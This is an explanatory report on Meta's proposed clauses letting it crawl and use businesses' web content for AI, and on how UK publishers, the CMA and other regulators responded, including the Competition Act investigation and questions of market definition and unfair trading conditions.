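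However, no person reads a website's terms when a crawler visits, and a fee in the small print could fail under the rule in *Interfoto*, the case about a photo library's late-return charge. Meta could then avoid a publisher's fee under the same rule that might help a small business avoid Meta's clause. A publisher can reduce this risk by writing to Meta with the price, so that the company cannot deny knowing about it. The fee would also need to bear some relation to the publisher's interests, because English courts will not enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to them.

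The Bright Data ruling suggests that a contract claim could fail, because Meta lost when it tried to use its terms to stop scraping by a visitor who had not logged in. Signal Census, an anonymous site that covers scraping law, argues that website owners in that position must rely on claims that require proof of concrete harm, such as overloaded servers. Newspapers are better placed than Meta was because they own the copyright in most of what they publish, whereas Meta's users own their posts. Newspapers could therefore sue over the copying even if the contract claim failed.

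Website terms prohibiting scraping would have been of little use to a publisher that had also accepted Meta's proposed terms, because Meta would have relied on the permission in its own terms. To that extent, MOW's two pieces of advice belong together, because a publisher would first withdraw its permission and then set a price.

Blocking Meta's crawlers is cheaper than either, and a publisher can reverse it in minutes. A successful block also prevents the copying, which deleting an account does not. The risk of disrupting its adverts discourages an advertiser from blocking all of the crawlers, but that risk disappears once it has closed its advertising account. A newspaper would probably still let in the crawler that fetches link previews, because a link with a headline and a picture attracts more readers than a bare one.

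Blocking crawlers can't withdraw a permission that a publisher has given in a contract. Still, blocking combined with a letter of objection was probably the best response available to a small newspaper in October. It would have kept out Meta's main training crawler for as long as Meta kept its promise to obey robots.txt, without losing the newspaper its Facebook audience.

### The right to object

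In October, some UK users tried using data protection law instead. Ramsey reported in *Facebook and Instagram plans to use UK posts to train AI models* that Meta had announced in September 2024 that it would train its AI on public posts by adults in the UK, after pausing the plan that June. Instead of asking those users for consent, Meta relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company use personal data if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives those people a right to object.

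Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, explained that users can object by opening the privacy centre, submitting a request about their privacy rights and filling in a form. The form has separate options for Meta AI and for information from third parties. Two Instagram users who posted instructions had received emails from Meta approving their objections. Cole, whose accounts are American, used software to appear to be in London and could see the options, but Meta's site then did not show the form. Cole suspected that the right to object might depend on where a person had created the account.

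This route helps publishers very little. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about identifiable living people, and a newspaper company is not a living person. An editor can object to Meta's use of their own posts, but not to its use of the newspaper's archive as a whole. The newspaper also cannot object for the thousands of people named in its articles. A freelance photographer who trades under their own name is in a slightly better position, because information about a one-person business can also be information about the person.

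It is less clear whether publishers can opt out their social media accounts. In May 2025, Meta was about to start training on public posts in the European Union. Members of the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, wanted to know whether the people who run broadcasters' business pages could opt out as individual users could (EBU, 2025). Even if they could, the opt-out would cover only what a broadcaster posts on Facebook or Instagram, whereas MOW was concerned about the articles on a publisher's own site.

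### Whether publishers left

No UK publisher appears to have announced that it deleted its Meta accounts in response to MOW's advice, though some small ones may have done so quietly. Most had good reason to wait, because they could delete their accounts as easily on 29 October as on the 19th, and by the 29th Meta had already moved the deadline to 20 November. A newspaper that followed the advice on the day Press Gazette published it would have lost its followers to avoid terms that have still not taken effect.

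## The regulator's "very alive" answer to Parliament

Publishers waiting to see whether the regulator would step in got a first answer on the afternoon of Tuesday 20 October, ten days before Meta's terms were due to start. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, and Will Hayter, its executive director for digital markets, were giving evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Hayter had discussed the CMA's new curbs on Google in a June interview, *Press Gazette meets the UK civil servant trying to regulate Google* (Ponsford, 2026).

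### The exchange in the committee

Veronica Wadley, Baroness Fleet, a Conservative peer, raised the subject. She had edited the Evening Standard and been deputy editor of the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph, so she knew the newspaper business and was likely to sympathise with it.

Hayter answered first and told her that the CMA had been hearing publishers' concerns, "both the public ones and the more private versions". The CMA had written to Meta the day before asking for information, and Hayter was due to speak to the company the next day. According to Tobitt, Baroness Fleet then warned that the terms would affect "almost every UK news publisher" and called them "clearly uncompetitive leverage of Meta's strategic market position".

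In competition law, leverage means using strength in one market to gain an advantage in another. The argument is that publishers need Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta was using that need to obtain material for other products, such as its AI assistant. Her point about the number of publishers was probably right, since nearly all British news publishers use Meta's services commercially. The point about leverage is harder to establish, because someone would have to show how strong Meta's position is and that the terms exploited it.

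Hayter replied, "I hear that characterisation," and described it as the complaint that publishers were making, without endorsing it. Officials have a practical reason for such caution. A company that the CMA later investigates can challenge the outcome by arguing that the CMA had prejudged the case, and a remark to a parliamentary committee would be useful evidence.

Cardell went a little further: "We share at face value the concerns. We need to understand it better". The first sentence seems to mean that the CMA would also be worried if the terms did what publishers said they did. Cardell did not say whether the terms did this or whether they were lawful.

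The phrase "very alive" comes from the headline of Tobitt's report, where it is attributed to the "UK competition watchdog". The article's web address has "competition chief" instead, so the words were probably Cardell's. In British official usage, being alive to a risk means being aware of it. The phrase showed publishers that the CMA was paying attention but did not commit it to any action.

### What the CMA had done, and what it promised

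Cardell told the committee that the CMA had heard about the terms "last week", the week Nieman Lab broke the story. Nothing in that account suggests that Meta had warned the regulator in advance.

It is slightly unclear who wrote to Meta. Tobitt credits the letter to Hayter, who told peers that "we" had sent it, but Cardell said "I've written to them". Hayter and Cardell were most likely talking about the same letter. If Cardell signed it, Meta would have known from the start that the matter had reached the top of the CMA.

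Hayter was due to meet Meta on 21 October, and Meta announced its first delay two days later. The CMA later wrote that the delay came "following active engagement" with its officials, but did not say that the engagement caused it.

Hayter promised to make sure the CMA had understood the terms and then to "work out what to do next". Neither official gave a date for that decision or committed to making it before 30 October. Publishers deciding that week whether to delete their accounts learned that the CMA was asking questions, but not whether it would act in time.

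### Informal and formal steps

Cardell said the CMA would consider what it could do through "informal engagement" and "formal engagement", apparently returning to a point from earlier in the hearing.

Informal engagement means letters, calls and meetings. The CMA tells a company about its concerns, and the company may change its plans to avoid an investigation. This can work within days, because nobody has to define a market or prove a breach. But the company is free to refuse, and if it agrees, the CMA may be unable to enforce the agreement. Outsiders may never learn what the two sides discussed.

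Formal engagement means using a power that Parliament has given the CMA, such as opening an investigation, demanding documents or issuing an order. The company then has the right to see the case against it, respond, and challenge the decision before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. This takes time, but a company that disobeys a formal order can be fined.

Negotiation and formal rules work best together. Cardell (2026) had told the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, in a letter of 13 July that the CMA had worked "constructively" with Apple and Google, which had agreed to change how they run their app stores. Both companies already had strategic market status (SMS) for their mobile platforms. If the talks had failed, the CMA could have written rules for them, so they had good reason to reach an agreement. The CMA could not make the same threat to Meta in October.

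### How a company gets strategic market status

The rules for designation are in Part 1 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which came into force in January 2025. To be designated, a company must pass all four tests below. The last column is a rough comparison, because the CMA has never formally applied the tests to Meta.

| Test | What the Act requires | How Meta compares |
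|---|---|---|
| Size | Turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK | Passes easily, with worldwide revenue of about $165 billion in 2024 |
| Link to the UK | A digital activity with, for example, a significant number of UK users | Passes easily for Facebook and Instagram |
| Market power | Power in that activity that is "substantial and entrenched", judged over at least the next five years | Probably the main point of dispute |
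| Strategic significance | At least one of four conditions, such as great scale, or many other businesses using the activity in their own work | Likely to pass, because so many UK businesses use Meta to reach customers |

The market power test is the difficult one because the CMA has to forecast how the market would develop if it did nothing, and whether the company's power would last. In 2020, after a year-long study of digital advertising, the CMA concluded that Facebook had market power in both social media and display advertising. TikTok has grown a great deal since then. In November 2025 a US federal judge rejected the government's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly in personal social networking, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. The American test is different, but Meta would certainly put the same evidence to the CMA.

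The CMA begins by opening an SMS investigation, which it can do once it has reasonable grounds to think it may be able to designate the company. It then has nine months to reach a decision, or up to twelve if there are special reasons. During that time it must publish its proposed decision and invite comments. A designation normally lasts five years.

Designation alone would not have stopped Meta's terms, because it does not require the company to change how it treats its customers. The CMA must write conduct requirements separately, consult on them, and show that each is a proportionate way of achieving one of the Act's aims, which include fair dealing. When the CMA consulted on its guidance for the regime, Meta argued that requirements should rest on "sound evidence and analysis" and that the CMA should not keep amending them without a material change of circumstances and proper consultation.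 Meta's own terms became public about two weeks before they were due to start.

The Act lets the CMA require a designated company to trade on fair and reasonable terms, and to explain important changes and give reasonable notice of them. The CMA can also forbid the company from using data unfairly. If any such rule had already been in force in October, it could have given the CMA grounds to act against the crawling clause immediately.

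The CMA designates a company for a particular activity, so a company can hold a designation for some of its activities and not others. Conduct requirements generally have to concern the designated activity.

For Meta, the obvious activity to designate would be social media, perhaps along with the advertising it sells there. Crawling newspaper websites to improve AI products is arguably a different activity. The Act lets the CMA restrict what a company does elsewhere if that is likely to strengthen its position in the designated activity. Baroness Fleet complained of the reverse, that Meta was using its position in social media to gain something outside it. The CMA would have a better chance if it treated the clause as a condition of using Facebook, because it could then argue that the condition was unfair whatever Meta did with the articles.

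### Why Meta had not been designated

The CMA chose to begin with other markets and has not opened an SMS investigation into Meta, so it has not found that Meta fails the tests.

The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) records that Cardell and Hayter appeared before the same committee on 7 January 2025, when the regime was less than a week old. National Technology News' *CMA quizzed as new digital markets competition regime comes into force* reports that Cardell told peers the government had approved the CMA's guidance on how it would use its new powers. Later that month the CMA opened investigations into Google's search business and into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. All ended in designations in October 2025.

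Search was a natural place to start because Google had held around 90% of the UK market for years. Each investigation also needs a large team, and after designation the CMA still has to write the rules and check that the company follows them. Politics may also have discouraged the CMA from investigating several American technology companies at once. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair, and they then pressed it to give more weight to economic growth and investment. But there is no evidence that this is why it left Meta out.

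The CMA itself set the spring 2027 date for its board to consider new candidates, and the Act would allow it to start earlier. In Google's case, the CMA opened its search investigation in January 2025, designated the company that October, and announced new curbs in June 2026, about seventeen months after it began. If the board chose Meta in April 2027 and the work went at the same speed, the first rules would arrive around September 2028, nearly two years after the proposed terms were due to start. The CMA could shorten this by drafting rules during the investigation, but it could hardly have had any ready for October 2026.

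This left British publishers with uneven protection. By February 2026 they could comment on proposed rules that would give them more control over how Google's AI features use their articles, as the News/Media Alliance did from the United States. They had no equivalent for Meta, although the issue was much the same.

### The British Act and the European one

Tobitt's report refers to the "Digital Markets Act", the name of a European Union law. The British statute has a longer name and works differently, although National Technology News noted the similarity between the two.

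The mix-up matters because Meta does have a designation under the European law. In September 2023 the European Commission named it a "gatekeeper", the law's term for a large platform that stands between businesses and their customers. The services covered include Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's advertising service. Gatekeepers must follow a standard list of obligations from six months after designation, and the Commission doesn't have to write rules for each company. The British regime takes longer to produce a rule, but the CMA can tailor that rule to a particular company's conduct.

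European law no longer covers conduct in the UK, so the CMA could not rely on the Commission's designation, and MOW had to complain to the two regulators separately.

### Could the CMA have taken formal action?

Tobitt's statement that the CMA was "unable to take formal action" was true of conduct requirements, but the CMA had other powers, some more useful than others.

The CMA could have opened a strategic market status (SMS) investigation into Meta that week. This formal step might have worried the company, but it would not have affected the terms for at least several months. The CMA can also investigate a whole market under the Enterprise Act 2002 and order changes without finding that anyone broke the law. Its investigation of cloud computing under that Act took almost two years.

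The 2024 Act also gives the CMA strong powers over unfair treatment of consumers. *Direct consumer enforcement*, a review of those powers by the CMA's executive director for consumer protection (Cochrane, 2026), counts 20 investigations since the consumer regime began. In the six months to October, the CMA also imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and updated its guidance on unfair contract terms. These powers are not a promising route for newspapers, because the law on unfair consumer terms protects individuals who are acting mainly outside their trade or profession, and a publisher that opens a Facebook Page to promote its journalism is acting within its trade.

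That left the Competition Act 1998, which does cover contracts between businesses. The CMA opened its case under that Act ten days after the hearing. It already had the power to do so on 20 October, but Cardell and Hayter had written to Meta only the day before and may not yet have thought they had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

Tobitt's statement was therefore wrong about the law, but more accurate about what the CMA could do before the deadline. Opening a Competition Act case does not suspend the conduct under investigation. To suspend it, the CMA must impose interim measures, and it must first tell the company what it proposes and give it a chance to respond. Doing all this between the hearing and 30 October would have been very difficult.

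Cardell had been careful to mention formal as well as informal engagement, which suggests that the CMA had not accepted that it was powerless. When the CMA announced the case, Cardell said it was using "the most appropriate powers available to us".

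## The request to suspend the terms, and Meta's own pause

The CMA had told the Lords that it was still deciding what to do, and MOW wanted an order from it before 30 October. On 22 October, Reuters reported that the group had complained to the CMA and the European Commission. MOW asked both for interim measures to stop Meta from bringing the terms into force while the regulators examined them.

### The complaints

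In comments quoted by The News International, Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded MOW, alleged that businesses with no real alternative to Meta would have to "sign away the rights to their digital content" and could not opt out. He also alleged that Meta might use the material to build AI services that compete with those businesses.

Competition lawyers distinguish exploitation from exclusion. Imposing harsh terms on a customer who cannot leave is exploitation, and the main evidence for it here was the contract itself. Using a customer's material to take away its readers is exclusion. To show that, a regulator would normally need evidence of how the rival product affects the market. MOW was in a hurry, so the exploitation allegation was more useful to it.

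Cowen also said that Meta would be free to scrape "nearly every website in the world". The clause's wording about shared links is nearly that broad, but it could not bind site owners who had never accepted the terms.

MOW's members include digital advertisers and publishers, but neither The News International nor Abu-Fadel names a company that joined the complaint. This could have become a problem, because the CMA must say who would suffer without an emergency order to justify one, and it needs businesses willing to provide figures. The NMA could bring in well-known newspapers, and the CMA later named both the NMA and MOW as sources of the concerns it had heard.

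Publishers' groups elsewhere in Europe made similar demands. The German associations BDZV and MVFP objected that week, and the European Publishers Council and other groups wanted regulators to suspend the terms while they investigated.

The CMA met Meta's representatives on Wednesday 21 October, and a CMA spokesperson later described "urgent discussions with Meta". The Commission told Reuters that it would assess the complaint under its normal procedures, and neither regulator promised an order.

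### Politicians' calls for a pause

Tameez lists a Nieman Lab article of 21 October which reported that UK politicians and German publishers also wanted regulators to stop the terms before the deadline. On 20 October, Baroness Fleet had pressed the CMA about Meta in committee.

It made sense for the politicians to direct their calls at regulators. British ministers can give the CMA a "strategic steer", a general statement of the government's priorities, but they can't order it to open a particular case or suspend a particular contract. Parliament could have changed the law, but not within nine days. Theo Bamber of the NMA appealed to ministers as well as regulators, but the most a minister could realistically have done before 30 October was press Meta directly.

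### Why a later ruling might come too late

The case for urgency rests on James Rosewell's earlier point that the harm from training is "irreversible". Suppose the terms had started on 30 October, and Meta had copied a newspaper's archive in November and trained a model on it in the new year. A Competition Act investigation can easily take two years. If the CMA then ruled against Meta, it could fine the company and order it to drop the clause. It might also be able to make Meta delete the stored articles, but the model would still have been trained on them.

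Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods to make a trained model forget chosen material, but these often suppress the material without fully removing it, and further training can bring some of it back. A regulator could go further and order a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had built facial recognition software from its users' pictures. Deleting a general-purpose model would be much harder to justify when British newspapers made up only a small part of its training data.

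This argument is weaker for the other use publishers feared, in which an assistant reads current articles to answer questions. Meta could stop that as soon as a regulator told it to. Publishers would have lost some readers and revenue in the meantime, but a court could at least try to estimate the loss.

Meta's 16 October revision had also made the argument harder to present, because MOW now had to persuade the regulators that "develop" covered training.

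Part of the harm would have been legal, because accepting the terms would have weakened a publisher's copyright claim. A later ruling might repair that damage. In 2007 the High Court held that a coal haulage contract was void after the rail regulator found that its terms abused a dominant position. If the CMA found that Meta's clause was an abuse, publishers could argue on similar grounds that their permission had never been valid. They could then sue over the copying, even if nobody could undo the training.

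### The legal test for interim measures

Abu-Fadel reported that companies seeking interim measures must show a risk of "serious and irreparable harm". That is close to the European test, under which the Commission must also find, on an initial assessment, that the company under investigation has probably broken the law. The British test has been easier to meet since 2014, when the threshold in the Competition Act changed from "serious, irreparable damage" to "significant damage".

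The CMA can make an order under section 35 of the Act only if it has an investigation open and considers it necessary to act urgently, either to prevent significant damage to a person or category of people, or to protect the public interest. It must first give the company written notice of what it proposes and why, and an opportunity to respond. It doesn't have to prove an abuse at this stage.

MOW's point about irreversibility was therefore essential in Brussels but only helpful in London. A British publisher could argue that it was about to lose a valuable licensing deal, even if a court might later compensate it. The reference to a category of people also helps small newspapers, because the CMA can consider the damage to publishers as a group. The CMA would still need some evidence of what AI companies pay for news and how far Meta's free permission would reduce those payments. AI companies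 keep many of their licensing deals confidential, so this evidence would have been hard to gather in a week.

Newspapers could also have argued on public-interest grounds that the terms threatened the supply of local reporting, which matters even to people who never buy a paper. But the CMA would have been cautious about using a competition power to protect journalism for its own sake, and would probably have wanted evidence of commercial damage as well.

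Timing was a bigger obstacle than any of this. On 22 October the CMA had no investigation open, so it could not lawfully have granted MOW's request that day, however strong the evidence. When it opened one on 30 October, Meta had already postponed the terms, so an imminent start date no longer justified an urgent order. The timetable the CMA published that day includes no step for interim measures.

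The CMA has rarely used the power. In September 2020 it ordered American Airlines and the owner of British Airways to keep honouring their promises about transatlantic routes, because those promises were due to expire during its investigation. That order preserved an existing arrangement, as an order against Meta's new terms would have done. Suspending the crawling permission in Meta's current advertising terms would be a bigger step, because it would change an arrangement that has been in force since at least August 2025. The CMA could consider doing so because its case also covers the existing terms, but it would have to explain why the matter had become urgent.

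The European Commission has used its own powers to issue an interim order against Meta. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta had banned other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp and then introduced fees for access. The Commission rejected Meta's argument that these companies did not need WhatsApp, and ordered Meta to restore the earlier conditions for up to three years while the investigation continued.

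That case shows that a regulator can meet even the stricter European test against Meta. But the companies in it had lost access to a service, which is easier to show than a gradual loss of readers or licensing income. The case also moved more slowly than MOW needed. After opening its investigation in December 2025, the Commission took about two months to tell Meta that it was considering an order, whereas MOW's complaint became public eight days before the terms were due to start.

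### Meta's assurances

Meta replied that the crawling terms covered only its advertising and business products, and that the update "does not change how Meta uses web crawlers". A spokesperson told Reuters, "This is not about scraping news sites."

These assurances were more relevant to the request for an emergency order than to the wider complaint about the contract. To decide on the order, the CMA would have had to predict what Meta was likely to do over the next few months. If Meta's crawlers were going to behave the same way on 31 October as on 29 October, the new terms would have caused little immediate damage. Meta's stated plans were evidence of how the crawlers would behave, though they did not limit what the contract allowed.

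They also helped MOW in one respect, because if the terms changed nothing about how Meta crawled websites, a short suspension would have done the company very little harm. A regulator considering a temporary order has to weigh the harm to the company against the damage the order would prevent. Meta did not publicly explain why it needed the clause by 30 October, and its later decision to postpone the terms without setting a new date suggests that it could manage without them.

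The CMA could have ordered Meta not to rely on the crawling clause against publishers and let the rest of the update go ahead. This would have been easier to defend as proportionate than suspending the whole update, and Meta would have had little reason to object if it had no plans to scrape news sites.

### From a delay to a pause

Meta announced its first delay in an email to Reuters on Friday 23 October. Rijo noted that the new date of 20 November applied to both the Self-Serve Ad Terms and the Commercial Terms. Meta said it wanted more time to explain to its partners "what's changing and what's not". It offered no new wording, so at this point it was treating the dispute as a misunderstanding. The European Publishers Council kept up its criticism because the contract still lacked the safeguards it wanted.

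Five days later Meta's Andy Stone wrote that the company had "heard publishers' feedback" and did not plan to make changes without a full consultation. This went further than Meta's earlier offer to explain the terms, because it implied that Meta might alter them, but Stone had still not ruled out 20 November. By 2 November the trade press was treating the delay as open-ended, as in *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely* (Hutchinson, 2026).

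On 5 November Meta removed the preview of the terms and replaced it with a notice covering four documents: the Commercial Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms, the Product Catalog Terms (which apply to businesses that list goods for sale) and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. The paused update therefore went well beyond the two sentences that most publishers were complaining about, and Meta did not say it would drop those sentences.

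According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, Meta published a plan on 18 November to collect objections, redraft the terms and present a new version in early 2027. Publishers can now ask for the changes they had been demanding, such as a contractual promise to obey robots.txt. But Meta is running the consultation itself and can reject any objection. When the CMA consults on a rule, by contrast, it must consider the responses properly, and a company can challenge it in court if it does not.

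For publishers, the pause had much the same immediate effect as the order MOW had asked for, but it is less secure. Meta could end the pause by announcing a new date, whereas it could be fined for ignoring an order. If Meta again gave only about two weeks' notice, the CMA could begin the process for interim measures immediately because it now has an investigation open. It would still have to move quickly to give Meta a fair chance to respond.

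### How much British pressure mattered

Meta retreated in stages, and British pressure cannot explain the first. Meta deleted the word "train" on 16 October, three days before the CMA wrote to it and before Press Gazette reported MOW's advice to delete accounts. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) places the deletion after the move to 20 November, which would make British influence more plausible. But Nieman Lab published an article about the new wording on 17 October, so the earlier date is right. Meta most likely deleted the word because of Nieman Lab's first report and the reaction to it.

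The UK has a much stronger claim to have influenced the delay of 23 October. That week the CMA wrote to Meta on Monday, questioned it on Wednesday and was considering MOW's complaint by Thursday. The Commission had received the same complaint but had not announced talks with Meta. The CMA's statement that the delay followed its "active engagement" fits this sequence, although the CMA had an interest in showing that its informal approach had worked.

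Meta's own explanation is compatible with the CMA's. Meta said it needed time to explain its terms to "stakeholders", and it may well have been thinking of the regulator that had just demanded an explanation. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta delays business terms update over data scraping concerns*, relayed Reuters' account that Meta had postponed the terms while EU and UK regulators sought clarity. Reuters also thought the delay might head off regulatory action.

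However, Meta delayed the terms for everyone, not just users in Britain. It has treated Britain and the EU differently from the United States before. In June 2024, it paused its plan to train AI on British and EU users' public posts. If the CMA had been its only concern, Meta could have postponed the terms in the UK alone. The wider delay suggests that it was also worried about opposition elsewhere, or that it wanted to avoid running different contracts in different countries.

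Opposition abroad grew over the following days. The European Commission welcomed the delay but still had MOW's complaint to assess. In the United States, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking him to withdraw the terms. An Oslo court suspended the terms until a final ruling in a case brought by ten media companies, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026). A Brazilian court issued a preliminary injunction after media organisations sued.

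It is unclear which of these led to the promise of a consultation on 28 October. EconoTimes reported the Norwegian ruling that evening, but Tameez places the ruling after Stone's post, so Meta may have made the promise before knowing the result. The CMA had not yet announced its investigation. Meta might have known it was coming, since the two had been in talks for a week, but neither side has said so.

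The CMA's investigation was already public when Meta confirmed on 5 November that the terms would not start on the 20th. Meta had responded mildly to the investigation. *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company as welcoming "the opportunity to explain our approach". By then, the courts in Norway and Brazil had gone further than the CMA by issuing orders that Meta had to obey. The CMA had only begun to gather evidence, though it was investigating on behalf of a larger market and could eventually impose a large fine.

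British pressure probably helped bring about the three-week delay and was probably one of several causes of the longer pause. Neither may have needed much pressure. Meta could go on crawling much as before, so it would lose little by waiting until 2027, while pressing ahead would have meant fighting publishers, regulators and courts in several countries at once.

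## The Competition Act investigation into Meta's terms

Although Meta had promised to consult publishers, the CMA opened its case two days after Meta paused the terms (Katz, 2026, *Meta Faces UK Antitrust Investigation Over Plans to Use Publishers’ Content*).

### What the CMA is investigating

The CMA named Meta Platforms, Inc. (the American parent), Facebook UK Limited and Facebook Ireland Limited, and it may add other parts of the group. Competition law treats companies under common control as a single "undertaking", so the CMA can hold the parent liable without first working out which subsidiary is responsible for the contract.

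The CMA is concerned that companies need Meta's platforms to find customers or an audience, and that Meta may be holding them to unfair trading conditions. The CMA also used the word "exploitative" in its press release and named advertisers as well as publishers. This is the exploitation half of MOW's complaint, so the CMA could win without proving that a Meta AI product had taken readers away from newspapers. But regulators have brought far fewer exploitation cases than exclusion cases, partly because they are reluctant to decide what a fair contract looks like, so the CMA has less case law to rely on.

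Rijo noticed that the press release doesn't use the words "crawl", "scrape" or "train". The CMA instead said the terms could let Meta collect content from businesses' websites and use it for its own products. The investigation would therefore still cover a new draft in which Meta only changed a verb, as it did when it deleted "train".

The investigation covers Meta's "existing commercial terms, or revisions to those terms". The existing terms matter a great deal to publishers that advertise, because the Self-Serve Ad Terms already let Meta crawl their sites. It is slightly unclear whether the CMA means to include the Self-Serve Ad Terms, because Meta has a separate contract titled "Commercial Terms", whose current version has no crawling clause. But the CMA writes the phrase without capitals and applies it to "businesses using its platforms and services", so it probably means all of Meta's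 standard contracts for businesses.

The published timetable has only one stage, "rapid initial information gathering", which runs to January 2027. The CMA calls the dates indicative and does not appear to have announced any further step. The Act sets no deadline for a decision.

During this stage the CMA can require Meta and other companies to hand over documents. Meta's internal emails might show whether its lawyers wrote the clause with shops in mind, and its records should show what its crawlers have collected from advertisers' websites since August 2025. Publishers can supply figures on how many of their readers come from Facebook and how much AI companies have paid for their articles.

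### How regulators define a market

The CMA must show that Meta is dominant in a particular market before it can rule on the terms. The usual definition of dominance comes from *United Brands* (1978), in which the European Court of Justice held that a dominant firm can behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. British law still largely follows EU judgments from before 2021, and the CMA may take later ones into account.

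Market share is the normal starting point for assessing dominance. Since the *AKZO* judgment of 1991, courts have presumed that a firm with a lasting share of 50% or more is dominant unless it can show otherwise. Under British guidance, a firm with a share below 40% is unlikely to be dominant. But the share depends on how the market is defined. Suppose advertisers spend £100 on social media and £100 on other websites, and Meta receives £60, all of it for adverts on social media. Meta would have 60% of social media advertising but only 30% of the combined market, so the choice of market could decide the case.

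Regulators use the hypothetical monopolist test to decide which products belong to the same market. They start with a narrow group of products and imagine that one company controls all of them. If that company could profitably raise its prices by 5 or 10%, the group is a market. If it would lose too many customers to another product, they add that product to the group and repeat the test.

A Facebook Page is free, so the CMA cannot ask what users would do if the price rose by 5%. It could instead ask what they would do if the service got worse or its conditions became harsher. For example, it could ask whether enough publishers would move to TikTok, YouTube or email newsletters to make it unprofitable for Meta to insist on crawling their websites. No publishers announced departures in October, but this is only weak evidence that they would stay, because the terms never took effect.

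Neither the press release nor the case page names a market, and Rijo found that the CMA had left open whether there might be more than one. The CMA hasn't explained why, but this is not unusual at the start of a case. If it defined a market before collecting evidence, Meta could focus on attacking that definition.

### Three markets the CMA could choose

| Possible market | Customers | Main evidence that Meta is dominant | Main difficulty |
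|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | People who use the apps | The CMA's 2020 finding of market power | TikTok and YouTube have grown since |
| Display advertising | Businesses that buy adverts | Meta had about half of UK spending in 2019 | Many businesses with a Page do not buy adverts |
| Access to audiences on Facebook and Instagram | Businesses that want to reach those users | Only Meta can provide this access | The same people can often be reached elsewhere |

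The CMA's 2020 study of digital advertising is the main British evidence on social media. It found that Facebook's annual revenue per UK user had risen from less than £5 in 2011 to more than £50 in 2019, which suggests that rivals were putting little pressure on the company. But people now use Facebook differently. In the American monopoly case that Meta won in November 2025, the judge noted that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent much of the rest watching videos of the kind that TikTok and YouTube also offer.

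The European Commission came to a different conclusion in a case about Facebook Marketplace, Meta's classified adverts service. Alessi (2026), a presentation on that case, lists personal social networks as a market in which Meta is dominant. The Commission's case covered earlier years, whereas the American government had to prove that Meta still held a monopoly at the time of the trial. The CMA will need British figures for 2026, which may differ from those for 2020.

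The 2020 study put Facebook's share of display advertising, which includes picture and video adverts on social media, at over half of a £5.5 billion market. A year later, the CMA's review of Meta's purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images, put the share at nearly half of £7 billion. In its earlier Competition Act case, the CMA was concerned that Meta was dominant in display advertising or, alternatively, in a narrower market such as display advertising on social media. That case ended with commitments in 2023, without a final finding, but CMA staff can build on that work.

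The figures are now less helpful for showing that Meta dominates advertising. In 2023 the CMA published Meta's own figure of £4-5 billion for its UK advertising revenue, but competitors' revenues have also grown. Press Gazette's recent estimate of UK advertising combines Meta with Google, so it doesn't give Meta's own share. Dominance in advertising would also support only the part of the complaint about the Self-Serve Ad Terms, because the proposed terms would also have bound newspapers that had never bought an advert from Meta.

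Access to audiences fits the publishers' complaint best, because they say they cannot do without it. British telecoms regulators set a precedent by treating each mobile network, however small, as dominant in connecting calls to its own customers, because a caller can't reach a number through any other network. *Kent v Apple*, which the Competition Appeal Tribunal decided in October 2025, is a closer comparison. Developers have to deal with Apple to reach iPhone owners, and the tribunal found Apple dominant in distributing apps to those users even though Android phones compete with iPhones.

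The comparison is imperfect because most people carry one phone, while many use several social media apps and also visit news sites directly. For example, if a newspaper reaches 40,000 people a month through Facebook and 30,000 of them also use its website or newsletter, it would lose contact with the other 10,000 by leaving Facebook. The more readers British publishers can reach only through Facebook, the stronger the argument that Meta controls something they can't replace.

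Meta is almost certainly not dominant in buying news for AI, since several other companies also license news. The CMA therefore has to connect Meta's power over distribution with its demand for content. The proposed terms link the two, because a business had to grant the permission in order to use the platforms.

### What the law counts as an unfair trading condition

The Act allows a company to hold a dominant position but prohibits it from abusing that position. Section 18 gives examples of abuse in wording that Parliament took almost unchanged from the EU treaty, which Alessi quotes. The examples include imposing "other unfair trading conditions" and making a contract conditional on "supplementary obligations" unconnected with its subject. The CMA has referred only to unfair trading conditions, but the crawling clause could fall under either description.

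The Act doesn't define "unfair". In the leading cases, courts and regulators have mostly asked whether a dominant firm needed the condition to provide its service, and whether that need justified how far the condition went.

*BRT v SABAM* (1974) is useful to publishers because it was also about copyright. A Belgian society that collected royalties for songwriters made its members hand over all their rights, including rights in songs they had not yet written, and kept those rights for years after a member left. The European Court of Justice accepted that the society needed enough rights to bargain with broadcasters, but held that conditions could be an abuse if they were not "absolutely necessary" for that purpose and unfairly limited members' freedom to use their copyright. Meta's clause also covers future work, because it lets Meta "periodically pull updates". But it is milder in one respect,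 because a publisher that licensed its articles to Meta could still sell licences to other companies.

In another case, the owner of the Green Dot, a German recycling logo, charged manufacturers for all packaging that carried the logo, even when a competitor had collected the waste. The European Commission ruled in 2001 that this was an abuse, and the EU courts upheld the decision. The charge did not reflect how much of the service a manufacturer used, and Meta's proposed permission similarly did not reflect how much a publisher used Meta's services. A newspaper that posted one link a week would have opened its website to Meta on the same terms as one that posted every hour.

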